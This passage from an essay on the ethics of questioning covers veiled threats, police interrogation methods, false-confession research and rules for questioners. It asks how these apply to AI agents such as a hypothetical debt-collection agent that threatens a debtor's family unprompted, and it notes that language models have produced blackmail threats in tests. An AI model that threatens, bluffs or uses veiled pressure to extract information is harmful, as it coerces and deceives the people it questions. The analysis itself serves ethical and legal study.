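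The result depends on the gap between the two points. If both kinds of hearer responded to directness in the same linear way, hinting would never be the best choice. Pinker and colleagues defend the gap by pointing to the burden of proof. Innocent drivers also make ambiguous remarks, so an officer who arrests someone over a hint risks a charge of false arrest. A regulator who punished every ambiguous text would also punish some that were only badly written. The paper adds that a speaker can make each remark a little more direct than the last and watch the reaction.

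To explain why people veil threats that nobody could miss, Pinker and colleagues suggest that speakers behave as if they had an audience beyond the hearer. An explicit threat means the same thing when repeated elsewhere, but a hint loses force out of context, so the speaker's denial only has to convince an imagined outsider. The debtor may be certain what the agent meant but doubt that anyone else would believe him. The 2008 paper presents this as a hypothesis with predictions, not as a finding.

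### Promises that nobody made

Experiments on police interrogation provide evidence that people understand implied messages. American courts have excluded confessions that followed explicit threats or promises of leniency, which gives interrogators a reason to imply them instead. In *Police Interrogations and Confessions*, Kassin and McNall (1991) used three experiments with undergraduates to test whether people understand these implied threats and promises.

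In the first two, each student read an interrogation transcript in which the interrogator promised leniency, threatened punishment, minimized, maximized, or did none of these. Minimizing means playing down the offence, in this case by blaming the victim of a murder. Maximizing means exaggerating the strength of the evidence and the size of the charges. The students then estimated the sentence the suspect would receive. Maximizing led them to expect a heavy sentence, as the open threat did, and minimizing a light one, as the open promise did.

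In *Examining Layperson Perceptions of Police Tactics in Suspect Interrogation* (Han, 2021), students expected an average sentence of 6.00 on the study's measure after plain questioning, 4.83 after minimization and 4.17 after an explicit promise. Yet they thought fewer suspects would confess after minimization (19.84) than after plain questioning (25.50), and more after an explicit promise (34.67). Minimization led them to expect a lighter sentence, but they did not see it as an inducement to confess.

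In the third experiment, mock jurors discounted a confession that followed a threat of punishment, but confessions that followed a promise or minimization made them significantly more likely to convict.

The Reid manual maintains that minimization doesn't communicate leniency and that suspects who infer leniency from it are thinking wishfully. Kassin and colleagues answer that the students in these experiments had nothing to gain from a light sentence and inferred one anyway. This is a good answer to the charge of wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that every such inference is an implicature.

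In 2020, Luke and Alceste tested two minimization tactics in six experiments of between 413 and 839 people each, which Palo Alto University's *Minimization techniques can maximize the chance of a coerced confession* summarises. One tactic was to insist that honesty would help the suspect, and 46.2% of readers mistook this for a direct promise. The other was to play down the moral seriousness of the crime. This also lowered the sentences that readers expected, but by making the crime seem less serious rather than by suggesting a deal. Warnings corrected the expectations of people who had read a direct promise, but not of those who had read either kind of minimization.

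The effect on expected sentences does not always appear. In Han's own study of 290 students, expectations did not differ by tactic, even when the interrogator explicitly promised leniency. The more consistent result is that people overlook implied promises of leniency. Of those who read the explicit promise, 95% said that the interrogator had offered leniency, compared with 37.1% of those who read face-saving excuses and 22.2% of those who read remarks minimizing the offence. Fallon and Snook, who compared minimization to the Trojan horse, found in 2021 that people who did infer leniency from it still called the tactic respectful, ethical and harmless.

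The collection agent could use the honesty tactic by saying, "People who are upfront with us usually find this goes a lot easier." This implies, without promising, that the man will benefit from being candid. If the agency gives nothing in return for candour, he has answered for a benefit he won't receive.

### Intimidation

A frightened person has a strong motive to do whatever ends the danger soonest, and a questioner who intimidates makes answering the quickest way to end it.

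If a debt collection agency tells a man, "Tell us where you work or we'll phone your mother about the debt," that is a threat, because the agency itself would cause the harm in response to his silence. "If you lose in court, the judge can order deductions from your wages" is a warning, if it is true and the agency isn't using the court case to make him name his employer. Threats and warnings can be hard to tell apart when the deployer controls the consequence. The answer then depends on what the man is entitled to, as with the insurer that threatened to delay a claim.

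A speaker who bluffs threatens a harm that he can't or won't bring about, for example by telling a man that an officer is on the way to his house when there is no officer. The bluff intimidates the man as much as a real threat would, and also deceives him. American law treats threats of violence similarly. As Camp reports, the Supreme Court held in 2003 that a speaker can make a "true threat" without intending to carry it out, if he means to put the victim in fear of bodily harm or death.

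Police also bluff by pretending that some evidence is still waiting for analysis, without claiming that it incriminates the suspect. Perillo and Kassin found in laboratory studies that this made even innocent people more likely to confess, apparently because they trusted the evidence to clear them later.

Often there is clearly nothing wrong with frightening someone by telling them the truth. For example, a hospital's triage agent may ask a caller with chest pain whether he has taken cocaine, and explain that the answer affects which treatments are safe. This may well frighten him into answering, but the danger is real, his fear is in proportion to it, and he needs the information for his own sake.

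However, a true statement can still mislead or intimidate. The collection agent might write that court officers removed furniture from 400 homes in the man's county last year. That figure could be accurate even if none of those cases involved a debt as small as his. He would assume that the remark is relevant, as Grice would predict, and conclude that his own furniture is at risk. The Detroit robbers didn't need to say anything false about the cashier's family either, because their questions implied the threat.

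It is harder to judge a warning that is accurate, relevant and proportionate, but that the agency chose because it had found in tests that frightened people reply. The man is as well informed as if a friendly debt adviser had told him the same thing, so it is difficult to say that the first message wrongs him, though it may reflect badly on the agency. The fifth reminder is easier to condemn, because by then he knows about the wage deductions and repeating the warning only adds fear.

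### Deniability on the record

Most of these tactics leave evidence in a log. A reviewer can count how many times the agent asked, check whether a ten-minute deadline was real, look for the records behind an accusation, or quote an open threat. Insinuation is the hardest to challenge because each sentence is harmless on its own. An implied promise is probably even less likely to be challenged than a veiled threat, since the person who hears it may see nothing to complain about.

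Speakers who rely on deniability have long avoided records. Camp opens with advice attributed to Martin Lomasney, a Boston political boss, to speak rather than write and to nod rather than speak. In *Trickery and deceit*, Kassin argues that interrogators get around the laws that ban coerced confessions by implying their threats and promises. He and his colleagues want police to video every interrogation in full. A full recording preserves what came before a hint, which may rule out innocent readings of it. In the model, recording therefore lowers the point at which a complaint succeeds. If *d*h falls as far as *d*c, veiled threats no longer have a safe range. With 30% of debtors resisting, the plain question is then the agency's cheapest option, at 10 compared with 30.7.

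An exact record can also help the person denying a threat. In 2017 James Comey, the former director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, told a Senate committee that President Trump had said to him in private that he hoped Comey could let the matter of Michael Flynn go. Senator James Risch read the words back from Comey's written record and pointed out that they contained no order. Comey agreed, but said he took them as a direction because the president had spoken to him alone. In Camp's account of the hearing, everyone accepted the quotation but disagreed about what it had meant in that room, and Comey's notes could not settle that.

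A text conversation has no nods or tone of voice, so its log contains nearly everything the agent conveyed to the debtor. Someone reading a single log could still take "It would be a pity to complicate that" as nothing more than clumsy sympathy. But the agency may hold thousands of logs, and if the line appears in them only after people have refused to answer, sympathy is no longer a reasonable interpretation. The debtor can't make that comparison because he has only his own log.

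## What is expected of human questioners

The debate over pressure and deceit in questioning is oldest in police work. Mistakes are also easiest to find there, because DNA or another person's confession sometimes proves years later that a suspect's first denial was true. Police questioning has two main traditions, one in which the interrogator tries to get the suspect to admit what the interrogator already believes, and another in which the interviewer tries to find out what the person knows.

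### Working towards a confession

John Reid, a former Chicago police officer and polygraph examiner, developed the Reid technique with Fred Inbau in the 1940s, and they published their manual in 1962. Reid's firm still teaches the method to police and others. Its president, Buckley, writes in *Principles of Practice* (2022) that the firm has trained investigators since the mid-1970s, including some from government agencies and private companies.

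The technique starts with an interview that isn't yet accusatory. The investigator asks 15 to 20 questions meant to provoke revealing reactions, for example who the person thinks did it. Guilty people supposedly avoid speculating, slouch or look away. If the investigator decides that the person is lying, an interrogation follows in nine steps:

1. The interrogator tells the suspect that the evidence points to him.
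2. The interrogator offers a "theme", which is an excuse that shifts the blame to someone else or to circumstances.
3. The interrogator cuts off denials.
4. When the suspect gives a reason why he couldn't have done it, the interrogator turns that reason towards an admission.
5. The interrogator makes a show of sincerity to keep the suspect listening.
6. As the suspect goes quiet, the interrogator moves from the theme to a choice of explanations, and takes tears as a sign of guilt.
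7. The interrogator asks the "alternative question", such as whether the suspect planned the crime or acted on impulse. Either answer is an admission.
8. The suspect repeats the admission in front of a witness and adds details that police can check.
9. The interrogator takes a written or recorded statement.

Only the eighth step tests whether the accusation is true, and by then the suspect has confessed. The accusation therefore rests on the judgment that he was lying, which is not very reliable. Kassin and colleagues review research showing that untrained people can tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, and that training doesn't improve this significantly. One study they cite found that answers to Reid's special questions did not predict guilt.

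Reid made his name in 1955 by getting Darrel Parker, of Lincoln, Nebraska, to confess to murdering his wife. Parker took the confession back the next day, but a jury convicted him. Another man later confessed to the killing, and the state paid Parker $500,000. In 2017 Wicklander-Zulawski, a large interrogation training firm, stopped teaching the Reid technique because of the risk of false confessions.

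### Working towards an account

British police changed their methods after a series of wrongful convictions. In 1972 three boys aged 14 to 18 confessed to setting fire to a house in London, and two also confessed to murdering Maxwell Confait, who lived there. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in 1975. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act, in force from 1986, required police to record interviews, to give detainees eight hours of unbroken rest in every 24, and to bring in an "appropriate adult" to help young or mentally vulnerable suspects.

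Despite these safeguards, officers still aimed to get confessions, often with tactics close to the American ones. After courts overturned the convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six for terrorist bombings, police in England and Wales introduced a model in 1992 called PEACE, named after its five stages.

In *preparation and planning*, the interviewer works out what is already known and what is missing. In *engage and explain*, the interviewer builds rapport and says what the interview is for. In the *account* stage, the person tells the story without interruption, and the interviewer raises contradictions and the evidence behind them only afterwards. At *closure*, the interviewer goes over the account so that the person can correct it. In *evaluation*, the interviewer compares the account with the other evidence.

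The account stage works largely because of its order. A liar has to commit to a story before learning what the police can disprove, while an innocent person can explain things before anyone has accused them. Either way, the interviewer doesn't have to say anything false. Under the principles behind the model, officers should also keep an open mind and test what they hear against what they can establish.

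Police officers don't always follow the model. The forensic psychologists Milne and May report that a national evaluation in 2001 found significant deficits in police interviewing. They attribute the continuing gap between the model and practice partly to time pressure and police culture.

The Méndez Principles of 2021 extend the same approach internationally. They are named after Juan Méndez, who called for such a standard in 2016 while serving as the United Nations' expert on torture. As the Association for the Prevention of Torture explains in *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering*, there are six:

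1. Interviewing should rest on science, law and ethics.
2. It is a whole process, from first contact to the analysis of the answers, with legal safeguards throughout.
3. Interviewers must identify and meet the needs of vulnerable people.
4. Interviewers need specific training.
5. Their institutions must be open and accountable, which includes recording interviews.
6. States must put all this into their own law and practice.

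Under the third principle, virtually everyone the authorities interview counts as vulnerable, because the authorities have more power than the interviewee, even if the interviewee is a healthy adult and only a witness. The principles also apply to intelligence and military questioning.

The Méndez Principles have influenced how a treaty is applied, though they are not a treaty themselves. The association's paper *The Méndez Principles on Effective Interviewing* (2022) reports that the UN Committee against Torture told Belgium in 2021 to be guided by them in training police, and praised Sweden for taking steps to make them governing principles there. The United Nations' *Manual on Investigative Interviewing for Criminal Investigation* (2024) combines the principles with PEACE. It warns that acts designed to arouse fear can amount to ill-treatment, and so can getting information by threats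 or by impairing someone's capacity to decide.

Supporters of non-coercive questioning based on rapport argue that it also gets better information. A research review by the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG), an American government body set up to question terrorism suspects, found that such methods were the most effective for getting accurate information. HIG had funded much of that research itself, but it needs results from its interrogations and had no obvious reason to prefer gentle methods.

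### Where police may lie

In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the United States Supreme Court upheld a confession that police had obtained after falsely telling the suspect that his companion had confessed. American judges consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a confession was voluntary, and a lie about the evidence is rarely enough to make it involuntary. In 2021 Illinois became the first state to restrict police deception of suspects under 18. Several other states have followed, but adults generally have no such protection.

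Section 136a of Germany's code of criminal procedure forbids police to deceive suspects, exhaust them, threaten them with measures the law doesn't permit, or promise them advantages it doesn't provide. Courts can't use a statement obtained this way, even if the suspect agrees to its use. Police may still use some cunning, such as not correcting a suspect's own mistake about what the police know.

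English law has no comparable list, but judges can exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair. In 1987 the Court of Appeal quashed a man's conviction because police had lied to him and his solicitor about finding his fingerprint. Canadian courts tolerate some police trickery, but in 2015 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police adopted an approach influenced by PEACE that avoids using deceptive information to overwhelm suspects.

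Courts enforce all of these limits mainly by refusing to hear a confession. That is a serious penalty for a detective who needs a conviction, but it would have little effect on a questioner who wants a name or an address and never intends to go to court.

### What a false witness can do

*The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) reports the most influential experiment on lying about evidence. Students did a reaction-time task on a computer, at a fast or slow pace, after being warned not to press a certain key. The experimenter then accused them of pressing it and damaging the computer. None had pressed it, and all denied it at first.

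In some sessions, an accomplice posing as another participant said she had seen the student press the key. This raised the share of students who signed a confession from 48% to 94%. Some students came to believe they had pressed it, and some even "remembered" details. Each of these responses was more common among students who had worked fast and faced the false witness than among those who had worked slowly without one.

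The experiment's result probably applies more to people who are unsure what they did than to people who know, since it is much easier to hit a wrong key without noticing than to commit a burglary without noticing. Later studies partly address this limitation. In one, Nash and Wade showed people doctored video of themselves taking money from the bank in a gambling game, and every one of them confessed. In a 2023 meta-analysis, the odds of a false confession were 2.88 times as high with false evidence as with direct questioning, and 4.34 times as high as with information-gathering interviews.

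Everyone in the 1996 experiment was innocent, so it couldn't show whether lying also gets more guilty people to confess. A police officer might accept some false confessions in return for many true ones. An experiment would need guilty participants too to assess that tradeoff.

### How much a confession proves

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, studied both guilty and innocent students. Each student worked on logic problems beside a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. They were told to solve some problems together and others alone. In half of the sessions, the partner asked for help with one of the individual problems, and most students gave it, which broke the rules. In the other half, the partner did not ask for help.

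An experimenter who didn't know which students were guilty then accused every student of sharing answers. He said the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating, and he asked for a signed confession. With some students, he minimized the offence by expressing sympathy, offering excuses and suggesting that signing was in their interest. He offered others a deal. If they signed, the matter would be settled quickly but they would have to do an extra session, and if they refused, he would bring in the angry professor. He used both tactics on some students and neither on others.

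The value of a confession depends on how much more often guilty people confess than innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt after a confession are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two confession rates. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the chance of guilt after a confession is

true-confession rate ÷ (true-confession rate + false-confession rate).

With neither tactic, that is 46 ÷ (46 + 6), or 88%. The last column below does the same for each condition.

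| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Ratio | Chance of guilt after a confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 88% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 84% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 82% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 67% |

A confession raises the probability of guilt by 38 percentage points when the experimenter uses neither tactic, but by only 17 when he uses both. If only one suspect in ten is guilty to begin with, a confession makes guilt 46% likely with neither tactic and 18% likely with both. An interrogator who picks suspects by their posture may well start with a similarly low proportion of guilty suspects.

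Pressure has some benefit here. Among 100 guilty and 100 innocent people, minimization alone would produce 35 more true confessions and 12 more false ones than using neither tactic. Someone who treated every confession as proof of guilt and every refusal as proof of innocence would correctly judge 70% of the people questioned with neither tactic and about 82% of those questioned with minimization alone.

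This defence requires counting a false confession as no worse than a missed true one, which criminal courts don't do. It also fails as the pressure increases, because adding the deal to minimization would produce only six more true confessions and 25 more false ones.

The exact ratios are uncertain because each group in each condition had only about 37 people. The 6% figure represents about two innocent students, and if one more had confessed, the ratio would have fallen from 7.67 to below 6. The evidence that each tactic produced more confessions overall is much stronger.

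Students in the "neither" condition were also under pressure, because the experimenter still accused them and repeated his script up to three more times if they refused to sign. The experiment therefore can't show how much a confession would be worth after a PEACE interview. *Studying Confessions* (2023) reports a later cheating experiment with 91 students, in which 17.9% of the innocent participants confessed.

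Russano and colleagues also asked the students how much pressure they had felt, on a scale from 0 to 10. Innocent students gave an average of 5.24 after minimization and 3.45 without it, while guilty students showed no significant difference. Sympathy and excuses may be a relief to someone with something to confess, but they could easily feel like a refusal to listen to someone who is innocent.

Defenders of the Reid technique correctly object that staged experiments with students can't reproduce a murder investigation, but false confessions could be either more or less common in a real one. An innocent murder suspect has far more to lose by confessing than a student does, but also faces longer and harsher questioning. False confessions contributed to nearly 30% of the DNA exonerations recorded by the Innocence Project, an American legal charity. These records can't show how often each tactic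 makes innocent people confess, because nobody knows how many innocent people it was used on.

### Is lying to a suspect fraud?

In *Police interrogation and fraudulent epistemic environments*, the philosopher Hunt (2025) argues that even if police lies produced only true confessions, they would often still wrong the people who confessed, because much of this lying resembles fraud.

One of his cases is Adrian Thomas, whose four-month-old son fell ill in 2008 and died of septic shock. A doctor wrongly suggested to police that the baby had a fractured skull. Over 9.5 hours of questioning, police falsely told Thomas that his wife blamed him, threatened to arrest her, and said he could go home if he confessed. He confessed, and a jury convicted him of murder. New York's highest court ordered a new trial, and a second jury, which did not hear the confession, acquitted him after he had spent six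 years in prison.

Hunt defines fraud as knowingly deceiving someone about a material fact to gain an advantage that injures their interests. "We have your blood at the crime scene" is fraud if there is no blood. Feigned sympathy is closer to what lawyers call puffery, the vague boasting that advertisers may lawfully use. Hunt makes two arguments against fraud, though he doesn't ask police never to lie.

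The first concerns institutions:

1. A political community and its institutions, including the police, are viable only if they protect people from their vulnerabilities, and people are vulnerable to fraud.
2. The police can provide this protection only if they don't defraud people themselves.
3. So a viable police institution must not create a fraudulent environment.

Hunt compares the police to a state that flies a green flag over a dangerous beach to sell more tickets. Swimmers have to rely on the flag, just as suspects have to rely on the police to know the law. The argument is weak because Hunt accepts that the American legal system is "viable" even though its police deceive suspects, so it shows at most that the system treats some people unjustly.

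The other argument concerns the individual suspect, and does more of the work:

1. If someone's act is based on police fraud, the act isn't voluntary.
2. If an act isn't voluntary, the person shouldn't suffer the harm that results from it.
3. So someone who confesses because of police fraud shouldn't suffer the harm that results from confessing.

In one example, police tell a woman that she faces 25 years in prison for a drug offence, when the real range is three to five, and she confesses in the hope of a shorter sentence. A lie of that size would normally invalidate her consent to a contract or a medical decision, and Hunt sees no reason why her consent to speak should be different. A critic could deny the second premise by saying that her punishment results from her crime, which the confession only revealed. Hunt agrees that her crime is one cause of the harm, but holds the police responsible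 for the part their fraud caused.

The main objection is that other people's interests may outweigh the suspect's. Police have a duty to protect the public, they usually need good grounds to hold someone, and a confession can put a dangerous person in prison. On this view, the lie may wrong the suspect a little but does much more good for everyone else.

Hunt gives two replies. First, nobody accepts this reasoning for torture, so the value of a conviction can't justify every way of getting one. The state may punish people only for what they did voluntarily, and he thinks fraud undermines voluntary confession much as force does. Second, the good results may not outweigh the bad ones, which include false confessions and a loss of trust in the police.

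Hunt does let suspects' interests give way in emergencies. If a man knows where a kidnapper has taken a child, police may deceive him to find her. Outside such emergencies, Hunt would exclude a confession obtained by deception, even if it were true. Suppose a murderer reveals where another victim is buried because police have threatened him with a death penalty that the state has abolished. Hunt says the police should recover the body, but the court shouldn't use the evidence against the murderer. Many people will find that hard to accept, and Hunt admits that good evidence would be lost.

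I think the objection is weaker than it looks. The interrogator doesn't know whether the suspect is guilty, so any weighing has to include the innocent people who would hear the same lie. But Hunt's line between fraud and puffery looks too permissive. He would let an officer insincerely tell a suspect not to lose sleep over what he did. The minimization in Russano and colleagues' experiment included similar sympathy, and false confessions were three times as common with it as without it.

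### Debt collectors, reporters and researchers

American law restricts debt collectors more than it restricts detectives. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 bars outside collectors from using false or deceptive means to collect a debt or get information about a consumer. A collector's first message must tell the debtor that the collector is trying to collect a debt and will use any information the debtor gives for that purpose. The collector can't threaten action it doesn't intend to take, or discuss the debt with an adult debtor's parents. If the debtor asks in writing not to be contacted, the collector must stop, with narrow exceptions.

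Journalists are allowed to deceive people more than collectors are, but they need a better reason. The Editors' Code, which most British newspapers follow, generally allows reporters to use subterfuge only in the public interest, and only when there is no other way to get the material. A reporter could pose as a patient's relative to expose abuse in a care home, but not to find out which actress is staying there. Under the code, reporters must also stop questioning anyone who asks them to, unless the public interest justifies continuing.

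Psychologists often have to hide what a study is about, since people who know an experiment is testing their honesty may behave better than usual. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits this if the study is valuable enough and no honest design would work. Researchers must not deceive people about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress, and they must explain the deception afterwards.

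The students in Russano and colleagues' experiment had agreed to a study of decision making, not to an interrogation. When two of them wanted to leave during the questioning, the experimenter ended the session and explained everything to them. At the end of the experiment, he told the guilty students that helping another student had been admirable. Most of the 83 students who answered questions 3 to 10 weeks later seem to have been at peace with the experience, since on average they thought the deception was justified and remembered only moderate stress. Their answers are encouraging, but these students had received a careful explanation, which real suspects don't get.

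| Questioner | Deception | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| English police | Courts may exclude a confession obtained by lying about evidence | May keep asking questions |
| American police | May generally lie to adults about evidence | Must stop if a suspect in custody clearly claims the right to silence |
| American debt collector | Not allowed | Must stop contact on written request, with exceptions |
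| British reporter | Only in the public interest, if nothing else will work | Must stop when asked, unless the public interest justifies going on |
| Research psychologist | Only if the study is worth it and needs it, with an explanation afterwards | Must let the person leave |

None of these questioners may use violence or threaten it to get an answer. The rules on persistence differ more. English police can keep asking because the public has a strong interest in solving crimes, but the suspect gets a lawyer, rest and a recording. A debtor gets none of these protections but can end the contact.

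The rules on deception mostly depend on who benefits from the answer. A debt collector seeks it for a creditor's profit and may not deceive at all. Reporters and researchers may deceive to serve the public or advance knowledge, but they have to show that honesty wouldn't have worked. An American detective also acts for the public, but may lie to an adult about the evidence without trying an honest question first.

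## Whether it matters that the questioner is a machine

The rules that bind detectives, debt collectors and reporters assume that these people know what they mean by a remark. They usually do, but an artificial agent may mean nothing by what it writes. Suppose the collection agency's only instruction to its agent about the man who owes $900 is to get his employer's name. After he refuses twice, the agent writes, "Then we'll have to phone your mother about the debt," and he gives the name. Nobody at the agency mentioned threats or thought of his mother. This is plausible, because language models have produced blackmail threats in tests without being told to.

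Fear made the man answer, but it is less clear that anyone threatened him.

### Can a program threaten anyone?

Many accounts of coercion and manipulation require an intention. Nozick's conditions for coercion start with someone who aims to stop another person from doing something, and Noggle's manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs or emotions go wrong. The best argument for this requirement is that it separates wrongs from accidents. A fallen tree changes what a driver can do, but it doesn't coerce him. If an artificial agent has no aims, its message may be more like the tree than like a robber's demand.

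*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that an account like Noggle's misses cases of manipulation, since a system's automated behaviour may come to manipulate people without anyone intending it to. The same goes for threats. The man has as much reason to fear the program's message as a clerk's, since the agency can phone his mother either way. Unlike the tree, the message makes a demand, and the agency can carry out the threat if he stays silent.

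Another approach keeps the word "intent" but defines it by what a system does. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This says nothing about whether the system has a mind. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, report a more detailed test from earlier research, under which a system aims at an outcome through an action if four things are true:

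1. The system could have acted differently.
2. It can recognise the outcome when it happens.
3. It predicts that the action will lead to the outcome.
4. The outcome is to its advantage.

The collection agent could have repeated its question or stopped, and it can distinguish a company's name from a refusal. Its predictions are harder to establish, but a tester could run the conversation hundreds of times with small changes. If the line about the mother appears only after refusals, and disappears when the instructions no longer ask for the employer's name, the agent is using the line to get the name. The last condition does not clearly apply, because the agent earns no commission and so meets it only if "advantage" can mean success at the task.

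The test is useful because it separates a systematic pattern from chance. A program that produced the same sentence once, at random, would fail it.

Camp's standard of the reasonable hearer works better here than calling any message that frightens someone a threat. A reasonable hearer would find a threat in the line about the mother but not in a polite reminder, even though the reminder might terrify a man whose last creditor was violent. Her standard and the four-part test are together enough to call the agent's message a threat, without settling whether programs have minds.

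### Who answers for the threat

The agency might still have made the threat, using the AI agent as an instrument, as it could use a letter. That is clearly right if the agency ordered the threat. If it ordered the agent only to get the answer, anyone who holds this view has to explain where the agency's intention to threaten lies. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we can impute intention to an AI from what its designer or user intended, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable.

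Foreseeable effects are the most promising of these, because the agency wanted a name and may never have wanted to frighten anyone. Baron argued that people can manipulate without intending to, as long as they aim at a result and are reckless about how they get it. An agency that tells a language model to get an answer, sets no limits and never reads the logs fits her description well.

A small agency might once have said honestly that it did not know a model could make threats. Developers can hardly say so now, and neither can a deployer that has read a log of one doing it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a deployer prohibited threats and tested the agent thoroughly, but the agent still made one. In an interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *The Law and the Robot*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo said that the law tends to assume that people intend what they do, or can at least foresee the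 consequences. He worried that a system's decisions could injure someone and leave no perpetrator responsible.

A deployer that isn't to blame can still owe the man something, just as someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith usually has to give it back. The deployer has his employer's name only because of a threat, so it should delete the name and tell him what happened.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked ordinary British and American people to read stories in which a person and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rate the person's and the AI's blame from 0 to 100.

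| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Person tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells the person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |
| AI tells the person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |

The second story is the closest to an instruction to "get the answer". Participants blamed the AI more than the person, though less than they blamed a human who made the same choice. They gave the person a blame score of 50, but the instruction may have had little to do with this, since the person scored 49 in the story where the AI also chose the goal.

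In a further experiment, adding a developer who had skipped security tests to the story lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged. Another version split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had given the same instruction. A deployer could apparently look more innocent just by putting more software between itself and the person it questions. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how a jury might react than of who is responsible.

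### The same standard, a stricter one or a looser one

The simplest position is that machines should meet the same standard as people. A person's fear and loss are the same whether a human or a machine typed the message, so an agent may not use a threat or a lie that a human collector may not use. Without this rule, a company could escape any limit on its staff by replacing them with software. But an equal standard copies the faults of the human rules. An agent that questioned adult suspects for American police could lie to them about the evidence, because detectives are allowed to.

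Supporters of a stricter standard point out that rules for human questioners rely on limits that nobody had to write down. A human collector can phone only so many people, gets tired and may feel ashamed.

Legal scholars made this argument well before today's language models. Calo (2010), in *Peeping HALs*, warned that a machine with social skills could replace a human "interviewer or interrogator" and work on a massive scale, without tiring and with an almost limitless memory. He drew on work by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who repeated psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people and found that people responded to its flattery and criticism. Thomasen, in *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire!*, added that a robot could monitor someone's reactions and respond with flattery, shame or intimidation to get more information.

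Some of the same qualities also draw people to AI. *Intimacy capitalism* (netwars, 2026) reports that Sue-Anne Teo, opening that year's We Robot conference, listed endless patience, long memory and sycophancy among AI's attractions. The netwars columnist was less sure about sycophancy, because many people dislike obvious flattery.

The case for a looser standard is that machines also lack some human faults. They don't lose their temper with a suspect or stay late to win an argument, and they can keep a complete record. Thomasen thought that designers could make it impossible for a robot to threaten anyone. That was plausible for a program with a fixed list of lines, but it is much harder with a language model, because a filter that blocks "We'll phone your mother" may miss a veiled threat such as "It would be a pity to complicate that."

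People may also find a machine easier to refuse. *Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained but non-expert human or a small AI model. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. This is encouraging if they felt freer to skip, but the AI also asked more than twice as many questions, so they had more opportunities to skip and perhaps more reason to.

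None of the three positions can be right about everything, because the differences between people and machines don't all point the same way.

### Scale and stamina

Calo's examples show that organisations were using this scale early on. SGT Star, a virtual recruiter on the US Army's website, could talk to thousands of people at once, and the Army recorded everything they said. ELLEgirlBuddy, a chatbot for a teen magazine, posed as a sixteen-year-old girl and sometimes wrote about problems with her body image. The company recorded millions of its conversations and used them to strengthen the bot's bond with readers.

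Reaching more people doesn't make any single message worse, but it means a mistake can harm more of them. The man with the $900 debt has the same complaint whether the agent threatened only him or 100,000 others as well. But if a badly worded line frightens one debtor in 200, a human collector who uses it on 2,000 people a year frightens ten of them, and an agent that sends it to a million frightens 5,000. Mistakes also vary more among human collectors than among copies of an agent, which can all make the same one.

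On the other hand, the agency can remove the line from every future conversation in an afternoon. Scale is therefore a good reason to demand more testing before an agent goes into use and quick correction afterwards, but a weak reason to change what the agent may say to each person.

A machine's tirelessness affects the individual more directly. B. J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher whose work Calo summarises, observed that computers can be more persistent than people, because people tire and respond to anger and shame. In 2004 the legal scholar Ian Kerr asked what would happen if bots harassed confused people into accepting services they didn't want, and noted that technology at the time could already do most of this.

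Thomasen lists exhaustion as a weakness of human interrogators. A tired detective may well become careless or cruel, but tiredness also makes him end the interview. An agent does not tire, so it stops only if its instructions or training make it stop, or if the other person leaves.

A deployer also cannot rely on people to say when they have had enough. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares how AI interviewers behave with real and simulated participants. Some of the interviewers, especially InterviewGPT, tended to repeat a question when the answer was insufficient. In the least comfortable interviews, people who preferred to disclose little disliked going into detail about sensitive topics such as discrimination. Many of the real participants said so only in a survey afterwards. A fixed limit on repeated questions would have helped them, while a rule that the agent must stop when asked would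 have done little.

### The avatar at the border

A machine with sensors could detect unspoken discomfort, but sensors can also reveal what someone is trying to keep secret. When Thomasen was writing in 2012, researchers based mainly at the University of Arizona were using funding from the US Department of Homeland Security to develop a kiosk for screening travellers at border crossings.

The screen shows the head and upper body of a virtual officer, who asks questions and may display pictures of contraband. Cameras and a microphone record the traveller's reactions. The software checks for signs such as a glance towards a familiar picture, widening pupils, changes in voice and rigid posture. It then decides by itself whether the traveller needs further screening.

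The researchers also tested the officer's appearance. People saw large male avatars as more dominant than small female ones, serious male avatars as powerful, and smiling female avatars as more inviting. In theory, a designer could therefore choose an intimidating officer for one traveller and a charming one for another.

Thomasen would apply the ordinary rules for human interrogators to what the machine asks, even if people turn out to talk more freely to it. She objects to combining the questions with sensors. If the kiosk asks an open question, such as where a traveller has come from, the sensors can at best indicate that an answer such as "Toronto" is a lie. If it lists possible answers, the traveller's body may react to the correct one even if she says nothing. The right to stay silent then protects her much less, because silence no longer keeps the answer secret. Getting information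 this way comes unusually close to literally bypassing someone's reason.

The trouble comes largely from the sensors rather than the machine, since a human officer with a polygraph raises the same problem. But the kiosk could also use each reaction to choose its next question, and could do so with every traveller.

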